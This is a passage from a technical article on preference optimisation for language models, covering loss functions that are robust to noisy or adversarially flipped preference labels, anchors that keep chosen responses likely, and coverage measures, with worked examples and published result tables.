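The last column shows why rDPO does not solve the problem of unanimous labels. As the margin on a single label grows, $L(m)$ goes to zero but $L(-m)$, which rDPO subtracts, keeps growing. The loss therefore falls without limit, whereas DPO's loss never falls below zero. In the gradient, rDPO adds $\frac{e}{1-2e}$ to DPO's weight, so at $e=0.2$ the weight on a pair never drops below 0.33. On a lone pair, DPO's margin grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, while rDPO's grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. Even mixed labels can give an infinite margin. At $e=0.2$, eight wins in ten are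 enough, because a 20% error rate would explain the other two results.

The cancellation holds only on average over many labels, so when each pair has one label, it relies on the network generalising across similar pairs. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove for a simple class of policies that the bound on the estimation error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)$. Under this bound, reaching the same accuracy takes about 2.8 times as many labels at $e=0.2$ and 25 times as many at $e=0.4$.

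Their theory also assumes that the developer knows the error rate. The next table shows what happens if the true rate is 10%, which means that a response preferred by 80% of people wins 74% of the recorded comparisons.

| Assumed error rate | Preference learned by rDPO | Best margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 74% | 1.05 |
| 0.05 | 77% | 1.19 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 80% | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2.20 |
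| 0.3 | no finite solution | infinite |

Guessing too low an error rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, which does far less harm than guessing too high. Preference labels alone cannot determine the rate, because a 74% win rate could equally come from 74% of people preferring the response, with no labelling errors. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest cross-validation. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset (HH), they tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and found that 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. But accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, so it's a weak test of a parameter that mostly changes the margin's size. Carefully relabelling a sample would be more informative.

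In IPO, lowering $\beta$ corrects for random label errors without a new loss. Errors at rate $e$ multiply the target gap by $1-2e$, which reduces 5 nats to 3 at $e=0.2$. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.06 restores the target to 5 nats.

### Reweighting pairs

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, avoid estimating an error rate. They use distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model on a whole set of distributions near the data. Their set contains every reweighting of the training pairs within a certain KL divergence of equal weights. The resulting method, Dr. DPO, has the loss

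$$-\beta'\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'}\Big),$$

where a smaller $\beta'$ allows larger changes in the weights. At the default $\beta'=1$, this is minus the logarithm of the average preference probability, whereas DPO averages the logarithms. The gradient on each pair is DPO's gradient multiplied by

$$w_i=\frac{\sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'}}{\frac1n\sum_j\sigma(m_j)^{1/\beta'}}.$$

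Pairs whose labels the policy contradicts get less weight. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a correctly labelled pair has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and a flipped pair has −1.0. At $\beta'=0.1$ the weights are 2.0 and 0.0, so the flipped pair has almost no effect. At the default of $\beta'=1$ the weights are closer, at 1.42 and 0.58.

Wu and colleagues' formula selects the nearby distribution that the policy already fits best, although they describe this as preparing for the worst case. A true worst case would give extra weight to the pairs with the highest loss, including the flipped ones. Choosing the best case makes sense if labels that the policy contradicts are usually wrong, but it discounts correct labels that are difficult to fit. It also doesn't keep margins finite, since with $\beta'=1$ and a flexible policy, a 6–4 split among annotators gives an infinite margin, where DPO would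 give 0.4.

Other methods do optimise for the worst case, but for a different kind of noise. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) considers users whose preferences differ from those of the annotators. Its two methods train the policy to do well under the least favourable preferences within a given Wasserstein distance (WDPO) or KL divergence (KLDPO) of the data. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) finds that guarding against changes in prompts, responses and labels all at once is too conservative and takes too much computation.

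*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) varies only the preference probabilities, within a limited chi-squared distance of their estimated values. Under the usual definition of that distance, an estimate $q$ can move by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, where $\rho$ is the limit. At $q=0.8$ and $\rho=0.04$, the worst-case probability for a policy that favours the preferred response is 0.72, and the best margin drops from 1.39 to 0.94. Smoothing shrinks the margin in a similar way, but here the shrinkage disappears as $q$ approaches 1. To keep the margin finite, the method therefore needs estimates other than 0 and 1, such as those from a split among several annotators.

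### Experiments with random flips

*ROPO* (2024) cites studies estimating that 20–40% of preferences in real datasets are incorrect or ambiguous. To test a method against known errors, researchers swap the chosen and rejected responses in some training pairs and evaluate the policy on clean data.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large to write positive continuations of film reviews, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier supplied the true labels and scored the results from 0 to 1. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.82 for IPO. DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99.

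This test is easy for rDPO because it was given the exact flip rate. At the start of training with $e=0.4$, rDPO's gradient weight is also larger, at 2.5 compared with 0.5 for DPO and 0.1 for cDPO, so some of the difference in results may come from larger steps unless the optimiser rescales them. On the real HH labels, with $e=0.1$, Llama-2-7B's win rate improved over the model before preference training by 51.2% with rDPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with cDPO.

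Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs and the percentage of responses that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's chosen ones.

| Method | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 61.3 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| cDPO | 63.5 | 61.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
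| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.5 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO leads in every column, but I would not put much weight on the win rates. Its win rate rose by five points when 40% of the labels were flipped, while its accuracy fell by more than seven. Better handling of label errors cannot explain that rise. Greater distance from the reference model does not explain Dr. DPO's lead over DPO either, since its KL divergence at 40% flips was slightly lower (7.96 against DPO's 8.32).

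A more recent comparison, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), separates correction from smoothing more clearly. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback with three random seeds and gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate. The scores are win rates against DPO trained on clean labels, so 50% would mean the label errors did no harm.

| Method | Lowest flip rate | Middle flip rate | Highest flip rate |
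|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| cDPO | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |

The results fall in the order the algebra predicts, and the gaps between them are large compared with the variation between seeds. rDPO recovers most of the lost performance at the lowest flip rate and about a third at the highest. The paper proposes a competing method, so there was no incentive to overstate rDPO's results.

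Smoothing does better in *CompassDPO* (2026), which flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset. Both cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline, and Dr. DPO was the strongest existing method. Smoothing may help when DPO would otherwise overfit and hurt when DPO's margins are already too small. Its effect would then depend on training length and $\beta$. Im and Li take training length into account in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysing a limited number of training steps instead of assuming convergence. They describe how generalisation declines as the noise rate rises for a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO.

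### Systematic errors

Random flips are a mild kind of noise because, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the majority label on each pair will be right given enough data. *RE-PO* lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and careless or hostile feedback as causes of real mistakes. If annotators consistently misjudge long answers, similar pairs carry the same mistake, and collecting more labels reinforces it.

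In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) simulated errors of this kind. They scored each pair with a randomly initialised logistic model of features such as response length, adjusted the model to reach a given flip rate, and flipped the pairs with the highest scores. They trained Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback and HH Golden, and two larger models on UltraFeedback only. Chosen and rejected responses differ more clearly in HH Golden than in UltraFeedback. Each cell gives accuracy on clean held-out pairs, then the win rate, as judged by a language model, against the model before preference training.

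| Model and data | Flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 58.6 / 56.4 | 59.0 / 66.1 | 61.7 / 54.9 | 69.8 / 66.9 |
| | 40% | 51.9 / 64.4 | 53.9 / 67.1 | 47.7 / 57.8 | 70.8 / 69.8 |
| Pythia-1B, HH Golden | 20% | 83.5 / 30.0 | 82.5 / 62.3 | 87.8 / 53.6 | 98.1 / 82.9 |
| | 40% | 58.6 / 26.9 | 60.9 / 49.1 | 56.8 / 54.1 | 98.8 / 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 73.9 / 62.9 | 75.2 / 64.5 | 74.0 / 59.8 | 78.8 / 65.1 |
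| | 40% | 65.0 / 56.1 | 65.7 / 56.1 | 64.0 / 55.9 | 78.9 / 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 71.4 / 45.8 | 73.0 / 47.8 | 72.0 / 44.8 | 78.1 / 61.4 |
| | 40% | 62.1 / 35.4 | 63.2 / 34.6 | 63.1 / 36.7 | 78.5 / 59.0 |

rDPO loses its advantage here. Its win rate is below DPO's in five of the eight rows, while cDPO's is above DPO's in six and equal in one. The likely reason is that rDPO pushes harder on every label in the expectation that errors will cancel. When they don't cancel, it learns the mistakes faster. Smoothing weakens the push on all labels, right or wrong, so it needs no assumption about where the errors are.

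Xu and colleagues' FA-DPO uses the noisy-label likelihood with a separate flip probability for each pair. A logistic regression estimates that probability from features of the pair, and training alternates between updating the regression and updating the policy. If the estimate exceeds 50%, the gradient reverses and the policy learns the opposite of the recorded label.

FA-DPO's scores are impressive, but the test suits it unusually well. Xu and colleagues limited its regression to length features in the flipping experiments so that it would not match the true flipping process exactly. In the example they plot, however, flip probability had a correlation of 0.95 with average length, so length features were nearly sufficient. Real annotators who struggle with long answers still judge some of them correctly, and FA-DPO could treat a preference that really does change with length as an error.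 On the original UltraFeedback labels, FA-DPO's accuracy was almost five points higher than DPO's, but its win rate was no better (66.9% against 67.0%).

Deliberate attacks are harder to handle than random errors because an attacker can choose the pairs whose labels do the most damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) found that a loss that relies on random errors cancelling out did well against random flips but not against targeted ones. Dr. DPO can make an attack worse if the attacker flips pairs that are easy to fit, because it gives those pairs more weight. WDPO and KLDPO remained relatively stable under the attack, but even without an attack, they ended some distance from the policy that DPO learns from clean labels.

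## How can the chosen response be kept likely?

Methods that keep the gap finite, such as IPO and label smoothing, still use losses that depend only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so the probabilities of both responses can fall together. To prevent this, the loss needs an *anchor*, a term that depends on the probability of a single response by itself.

The examples below reuse the pair about South Africa's president. Updates from other pairs have now lowered both log-ratios by 4 nats, to −2 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one. At $\beta=0.1$ the DPO loss stays at 0.554, whereas an anchor should make the loss rise.

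### Fine-tuning on the chosen response

The simplest anchor is an SFT term on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|},$$

where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. If the chosen answer has 40 tokens and $\alpha=1$, the fall of 4 nats raises the loss by 0.1. The term pushes the chosen log-probability up with a weight of $1/40=0.025$ at any margin. DPO's own push, 0.043 here, fades as the margin grows, so the SFT term matters most on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

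In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used this loss to improve the reasoning of Llama-2-70B-chat. For each GSM8K training problem, they sampled 30 solutions and paired correct ones with incorrect ones, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. Each trained model then generated the solutions for the next round and served as the reference model in that round. They used similar procedures for MATH and for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

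| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO after SFT | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with SFT term, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with SFT term, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

Fine-tuning before DPO was not a substitute for adding an SFT term to the DPO loss. On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less likely under DPO alone, especially after prior fine-tuning, but more likely when the SFT term was added. SFT alone made the incorrect solutions more likely along with the correct ones.

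Preventing displacement probably does not explain all of the benefit, much of which may come from imitating correct solutions. On ARC-Challenge, one round of the combined loss gained 7.0 points, the sum of the separate gains from SFT (2.0) and DPO (5.0). On GSM8K, it gained 17.5 points, compared with 9.6 for SFT and 6.2 for DPO. On MATH, the SFT term helped even though DPO did not lower the chosen log-probabilities, and SFT alone gained 4.3 points, compared with 5.2 for the combined loss. Pang and colleagues also mention no separate hyperparameter search for the DPO baseline.

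*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows the combination as a setting in TRL, a training library, with equal weights on the two losses. Using it is easy, but choosing the SFT weight $\alpha$ is harder. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) plotted the loss for a pair with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. The loss still behaved like DPO's with $\alpha$ at 0.01 or 0.1, behaved well at 1, and pulled the policy far from the reference model at 10. They warn that at $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the SFT term pushes the chosen response at least ten times as hard as DPO does. That is true of their version, which does not divide the SFT loss by length. With the division, at the same settings, the SFT push on a 200-token answer starts at a tenth of DPO's, so one needs to know which version is in use to interpret a value of $\alpha$.

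### The SFT term as pessimism about rewards

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive the SFT term from a theory of overoptimisation. Preference labels leave many reward functions possible, and some of these give high rewards to responses that nobody compared. To guard against them, the theory imagines an adversary who picks the reward function that makes the policy look worst relative to a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The adversary also pays a price for fitting the labels badly. The learner then picks the policy with the best worst case:

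$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)+\mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the labels, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the pessimism. The baseline is needed because we can learn only the differences between rewards from the labels.

If the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter, one can solve for the policy first. For a fixed reward function, the best policy is the familiar RLHF optimum, and its regularised reward is $\beta\log Z(x)$. Subtracting the reward of a baseline response $y$ leaves $\beta\log Z(x)-r(x,y)$, which equals $-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ by the same substitution that produced DPO. The reference probability is a constant, so the objective becomes

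$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

If the chosen responses are the baseline, the second term is ordinary SFT. The adversary appears only in the derivation, so training never has to search for a bad reward function.

In a small example from the paper, response a is preferred to b in the only label, and response c, the worst of the three, has not been compared with either. The DPO loss can reach its minimum when the model gives a and c a probability of 50% each. With the SFT term, the minimum is at 100% a. The SFT term therefore rules out c, but it also removes all variety, and the margin between a and b is still infinite.

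With this baseline, the SFT term is a regulariser but not a prior, because it reuses the labels. The theory also allows the baseline to be responses from the reference model. The term then equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ up to a constant and a factor of $\eta\beta$, and it adds information from outside the labels. This divergence becomes infinite if the policy assigns zero probability to a response that the reference model can produce, so, unlike the RLHF penalty, it would keep DPO's margins finite.

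The theorem concerns how far the learned policy's true reward falls short of some competing policy's. Liu and colleagues show that this shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ independent comparisons, under these assumptions:

- Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the true reward function is among the candidates.
- All rewards lie between 0 and some limit $R$, and the set of candidate reward functions is not too complex.
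- The data cover the competing policy, in the sense that a reward function that predicts the compared pairs well must also predict the average reward difference between that policy and the baseline. The data need not cover bad policies.
- Both $\eta$ and $\beta$ shrink as $N$ grows.
- To swap the maximum and minimum, the candidate set must be compact and, roughly speaking, contain the averages of its members. Linear reward functions can meet this condition, but those that a fixed neural network can represent generally do not.

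The theorem is more useful for justifying the form of the term than for predicting performance. The bound contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, which is about 22,000 at $R=5$. With 60,000 comparisons, the upper bound on the shortfall is then above 50, although no policy can fall short by more than 5. The theorem also applies to the exact minimum of the loss, which a training run may not reach.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on two SFT models with about 7 billion parameters each. One was based on Mistral and trained on UltraFeedback, and the other was based on Gemma and trained on a smaller mixture of datasets. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates in per cent.

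| | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, MT-Bench | Gemma, AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 7.19 | 5.09 | 8.35 | 7.27 |
| DPO | 21.15 | 7.28 | 15.36 | 7.69 |
| DPO with SFT term | 23.28 | 7.38 | 15.51 | 7.92 |

The term kept the chosen responses noticeably more likely, but it improved on DPO much less than DPO improved on the reference model. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the models trained with the term beat DPO 56% and 54% of the time. Each comparison used 150 examples, which gives a standard error of about 4 points, so either result could be due to chance. A length-normalised version did better on GSM8K, raising the Gemma model's score from 45.4% to 49.9%, while DPO left it at 45.3%.

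The value of $\eta$ is unclear. The text gives 0.005, but the table of settings lists 0.01 and 0.05, which may be mislabelled values of $\beta$. At $\eta=0.005$, the formula implies that the push from SFT is 1% as strong as the push from DPO at the start of training, and exceeds it only when the margin passes 5.3.

### DPO-Positive

The SFT term keeps pushing even when the chosen response is already more likely than under the reference model. DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when that response falls below its reference probability. Cho and colleagues give its loss, in which $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards, as

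$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_w-r_l-\lambda\max(0,-r_w)\big)\big].$$

Before its probability falls, the chosen answer about South Africa's president has $r_w=0.2$, and the loss is the same as DPO's. Afterwards, $r_w=-0.2$. With $\lambda=10$, the penalty subtracts 2 from the margin of 0.3, which raises the loss from 0.554 to 1.87. The expression inside $\sigma$ is then $(1+\lambda)r_w-r_l$, so the loss pushes the chosen response up 11 times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. MaPPO has the same form, with a score gap of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and a larger $\beta$.

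Keeping the chosen response likely matters most for pairs that differ in only a few tokens. Suppose two maths solutions are identical except that one says $9\times6=54$ and the other $9\times6=56$. The text before the error has the same context in both, so DPO's upward and downward pushes on its probability cancel. DPO makes the intended correction at the error itself, but it causes problems in the identical text that follows, where the contexts now differ.

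Raising the log-probability of a token that has probability $p$ raises its score in proportion to $1-p$. Suppose two solutions differ in one number, and a later token has probability 0.9 after the correct number and 0.6 after the wrong one. DPO pushes the token's score up with strength 0.1 in the correct solution and down with strength 0.4 in the wrong one. Because the two contexts are nearly the same, the network changes the score by about the same amount in both. The net change is $0.1-0.4=-0.3$, so the token becomes less likely even in the correct solution. If 40 tokens follow the error, the correct number gains probability, but up to 40 later tokens can lose it. DPOP multiplies the upward push by $1+\lambda$, which makes the net change positive in this example when $\lambda$ exceeds 3. This cancellation doesn't occur when the two responses have little in common.

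This mechanism depends on how similarly the network represents the two contexts, so the number of differing tokens is only a rough indicator of displacement. This is consistent with the experiments by Razin and colleagues, in which edit distance did not predict displacement.

DPOP also lets the policy keep the chosen response below its reference probability, because pushing the rejected response further down can offset the penalty. If the log-ratios in the example were −2 for the chosen response and −100 for the rejected one, the loss would be only 0.0004. Cho and colleagues address this with bounded DPO, which replaces the policy's probability of the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. With an equal mixture, lowering the policy's probability of the rejected response to zero adds at most 0.69 nats to the gap, so the rest must come from the chosen response.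 They prove that the chosen response then never falls below half its reference probability, but the proof covers only a dataset with a single pair and training in which every step lowers the loss.

### Proximalised preference optimisation

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, look for the missing anchor inside DPO. If a share $p$ of annotators prefer the first response in a pair with margin $m$, then, because $\log\sigma(m)-\log\sigma(-m)=m$, the average DPO loss splits exactly into two parts:

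$$-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)=-\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\,m\;-\;\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big].$$

Only the $-(p-\tfrac12)m$ part uses the labels. Averaged over all pairs, it pushes each response up or down in proportion to its average win rate minus one half. The bracketed part is a regulariser that is smallest at $m=0$, where the two responses have the same relative probability as under the reference model. For a margin of 0.3 and a single label, the parts are −0.150 and 0.704, which add up to the DPO loss of 0.554.

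The regulariser needs no labels, so it can be applied to any two responses. If it were applied to every possible pair, it would be lowest only when the policy equals the reference model. DPO applies it only to labelled pairs, so the probabilities of both responses in a pair can fall by the same factor without increasing the loss. Guo and colleagues call this *likelihood underdetermination*, because the loss fixes the ratio of the two probabilities but not their level.

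Restoring the complete regulariser determines the absolute probabilities of the responses. If an optimum exists, every response without a label ends up at the same multiple $C$ of its reference probability. Preferred responses end up at a higher multiple and rejected ones at a lower multiple. With one pair per prompt, the chosen response therefore has the largest multiple. Because all probabilities sum to one, the multiples average to one under the reference model, so the largest must be above one and the chosen response must end above its reference probability.

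Nobody can compute the regulariser over all possible texts, so proximalised preference optimisation (PRO) treats all unlabelled responses as a single *hyper response* $\mathcal{H}$. Its probability is one minus that of the labelled responses. For a labelled pair, PRO adds a tie between each response and $\mathcal{H}$ to the DPO loss. Since $\mathcal{H}$ contains almost everything the model could write, its implicit reward $r_{\mathcal{H}}$ is close to zero, and Guo and colleagues set it to zero in all their experiments. The loss on one pair is then

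$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)-\tfrac12\sum_{y\in\{w,l\}}\big[\log\sigma(r_y)+\log\sigma(-r_y)\big].$$

PRO's added terms have the form of a prior, unlike most of the terms that papers describe as priors. Each is the negative logarithm of a proper density, up to a constant, and the density peaks at an implicit reward of zero. PRO is therefore a MAP estimate with a prior on each response's implicit reward. On a single pair that the policy can fit freely, the optimal implicit rewards are about +0.76 and −0.76, which gives a margin of about 1.5. At $\beta=0.1$, the log-ratios are +7.6 and −7.6. But the loss repeats the penalty with every label, so a hundred unanimous labels give the same margin as one, as with label smoothing.

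The next table compares the pushes on the two log-probabilities, with a plus sign marking an upward push. The "mild fall" case is the South Africa pair, with log-ratios of −2 and −5. The "collapse" case is the printer pair from the MaPPO paper, with log-ratios of −107 and −400. Both chosen answers are treated as 40 tokens long.

| Loss (β = 0.1) | Mild fall, chosen | Mild fall, rejected | Collapse, chosen | Collapse, rejected |
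|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.043 | −0.043 | 0 | 0 |
| With SFT term, α = 1 | +0.068 | −0.043 | +0.025 | 0 |
| DPOP, λ = 10 | +0.930 | −0.085 | +1.100 | −0.100 |
| PRO | +0.048 | −0.030 | +0.050 | +0.050 |

PRO applies a weak correction when likelihood falls slightly. After a collapse, it raises the likelihood of both responses, because it penalises distance from the reference model in either direction.

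The method's weak point is the hyper response $\mathcal{H}$, which groups the unlabelled responses together. Guo and colleagues argue that fixing the total probability of $\mathcal{H}$ keeps any single unlabelled response from growing without limit. But that total is usually close to one, so a lot of probability can still shift between responses within $\mathcal{H}$. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, most pairs contained two refusals. The model's other refusals and its harmful answers would both belong to $\mathcal{H}$, so the penalty would not change if probability shifted from one to the other.

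Guo and colleagues first trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's HH data at $\beta=0.1$. During training, responses grew sharply longer and the win rate fell under DPO, while length and win rate stayed roughly constant under PRO. The judge was instructed to reward conciseness, so length and win rate are not independent evidence. They then trained a Mistral-7B SFT model on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best results over a range of $\beta$. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions.

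| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 8.69 | 4.29 | 4.87 | 2.40 | 51.54 |
| DPO | 18.36 | 19.80 | 5.52 | 19.22 | 61.77 |
| KTO | 17.39 | 14.60 | 5.98 | 25.69 | 55.38 |
| PRO | 20.21 | 19.56 | 6.06 | 29.02 | 61.26 |

PRO beats DPO most clearly on IFEval, while the two have nearly the same ARC scores and raw win rates. During training, the implicit rewards of chosen responses rose and then steadily declined under DPO, but stayed positive under PRO.

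PRO also works with single responses labelled good or bad, and the strength of the regulariser can then be set separately. When Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good responses in the HH data, the model trained at the default strength of 2.5 had a win rate of 5.6% and produced a lot of meaningless text. Raising the strength to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% from the full dataset. Raising $\beta$ instead did not help.

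### When a falling probability is harmless

DPO often improves a model while making the chosen responses less likely, as it did with Llama-2-70B-chat on GSM8K and the Mistral model on AlpacaEval 2. The lost probability can go to other wordings of the same answer or to better answers that are not in the data.

The average log-probability of the chosen responses must also fall when the reference model already matches their distribution, because any change to the policy lowers it. DPOP would then penalise every change, including one that moves probability to better responses.

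An SFT term does the most harm when the chosen responses are mediocre. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, a chosen response only had to beat one other draw from the reference model. The table shows the policies that unlimited labels would produce at $\beta=1$.

| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 |
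| Chosen responses | 47% | 37% | 16% | 0.69 |
| DPO | 28% | 38% | 34% | 1.06 |
| DPO with SFT term, α = 1 | 42% | 39% | 19% | 0.76 |

The SFT term removes more than half of DPO's improvement over the reference model. Because the data are complete, the term has nothing to protect against, so this example shows only its drawback. Guo and colleagues similarly object that added supervised signals may compromise the purpose of alignment.

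The maths experiments avoid this drawback because a program had checked that the chosen solutions reached the right answer, so they were worth imitating. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear how their method would do on general instructions without a clear best answer, or whether the SFT term is necessary when the responses come from other models. A developer whose chosen responses are only slightly better than the rejected ones could instead use samples from the initial model as the baseline. The theory behind the SFT term allows this, but Liu and colleagues used the chosen responses in their experiments.

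## What guards against responses the data do not cover?

An anchor limits how much probability the chosen response can lose, but it does little to control the many other responses a model might write. *Coverage* is the extent to which preference data include the responses that a policy would produce. Where coverage is poor, the estimated reward for a response is a guess based on other responses, and training can lead the policy towards text that nobody has judged.

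### A response that nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: short, medium-length and rambling. The reference model gives them probabilities of 49%, 50% and 1%. Annotators compare only the short and medium-length responses and prefer the medium-length one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.

In the three-response example from Rafailov and colleagues, a policy that can be any distribution could move nearly all its probability to the rambling answer without raising DPO's loss. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. If the policy is flexible and each response appears in only one pair, DPO's loss is lowest when the policy gives the rejected responses no probability and the chosen ones some, however little. Such a policy could put almost all its probability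 on responses outside the data.

In a real network, the responses share parameters, so training on the two compared answers also changes the probability of the third. As an extreme case, suppose the estimated reward depends only on length and is 0 for the short answer, $w$ for the medium one and $2w$ for the rambling one. The table shows DPO's policy at $\beta=0.1$ as $w$ grows during training.

| Estimated w | Implied preference for medium over short | Short | Medium | Rambling |
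|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 10% | 78% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.2% | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 73% | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

With unlimited labels, DPO reaches the last row. The medium answer gains probability at first and then loses nearly all of it, because DPO extrapolates to an answer that nobody compared. This happens even though no label is wrong and the margin is only 1.

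Fisch and colleagues analyse a similar failure in a bag-of-words model, which gives each token a single probability regardless of its position. If the chosen response is "good clear answer" and the rejected one is "good vague answer", DPO makes "clear" more likely and "vague" less likely. The string "clear clear clear" then gains more than the chosen response. They prove that an upper bound on the chosen response's probability falls at every training step, and that it falls faster when the two responses are similar.

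### Measuring coverage

Theorists measure coverage with a *concentrability coefficient*. Let $\pi_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. For a policy $\pi$, the coefficient is

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The coefficient equals 1 if the policy matches the data source and is large if the policy often writes responses that are rare in the data. If the reference model produced the data in the example, a policy that always writes the medium answer has a coefficient of $1/0.5=2$, and one that always writes the rambling answer has a coefficient of $1/0.01=100$.

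A *single-policy* guarantee limits how far the learned policy can fall short of some good policy $\pi^\star$, and the limit depends only on that policy's coefficient $C^{\pi^\star}$. An *all-policy* guarantee depends on $\max_\pi C^\pi$, the coefficient of the worst-covered policy under consideration. Because the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the coefficient, matching the "always medium" policy would take 50 times as many labels under the all-policy guarantee as under the single-policy one. Adding one absurd response with a probability of one in a million would raise the maximum coefficient to a million, even though no sensible policy would produce that response. Because the data source's own coefficient is 1, a single-policy guarantee also implies that training cannot make the policy much worse than the data source.

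Measuring coverage on exact strings can make it look worse than it is. In the pair about South Africa's president, GPT-4's answer has a log-probability of −42 under the reference model, so a policy that always writes that string has a coefficient of about $10^{18}$. But if 20% of the reference model's responses name Ramaphosa, a policy that writes only those responses, in the same proportions as the reference model, has a coefficient of 5.

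Methods with single-policy guarantees usually rely on *pessimism*, valuing a policy near the low end of the range of values consistent with the data. A poorly covered response then needs a very high estimated reward to be preferred despite the uncertainty about it. DPO has no such mechanism, and its known guarantees are all-policy ones.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to provide pessimism. With enough labels, estimated reward differences are accurate on average over responses from the data source. Over the policy's responses, the average error can be up to about $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ times larger. The penalty should therefore grow with $C^\pi$, but the KL divergence grows far more slowly.

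Suppose a policy gives 10% probability to a response that has one chance in a million under the reference model, and keeps the reference model's proportions among all other responses. Its KL divergence is 1.1 nats and its coefficient is about 10,000. If the response had one chance in a trillion instead, the KL divergence would rise only to 2.4 nats, but the coefficient would rise to ten billion.

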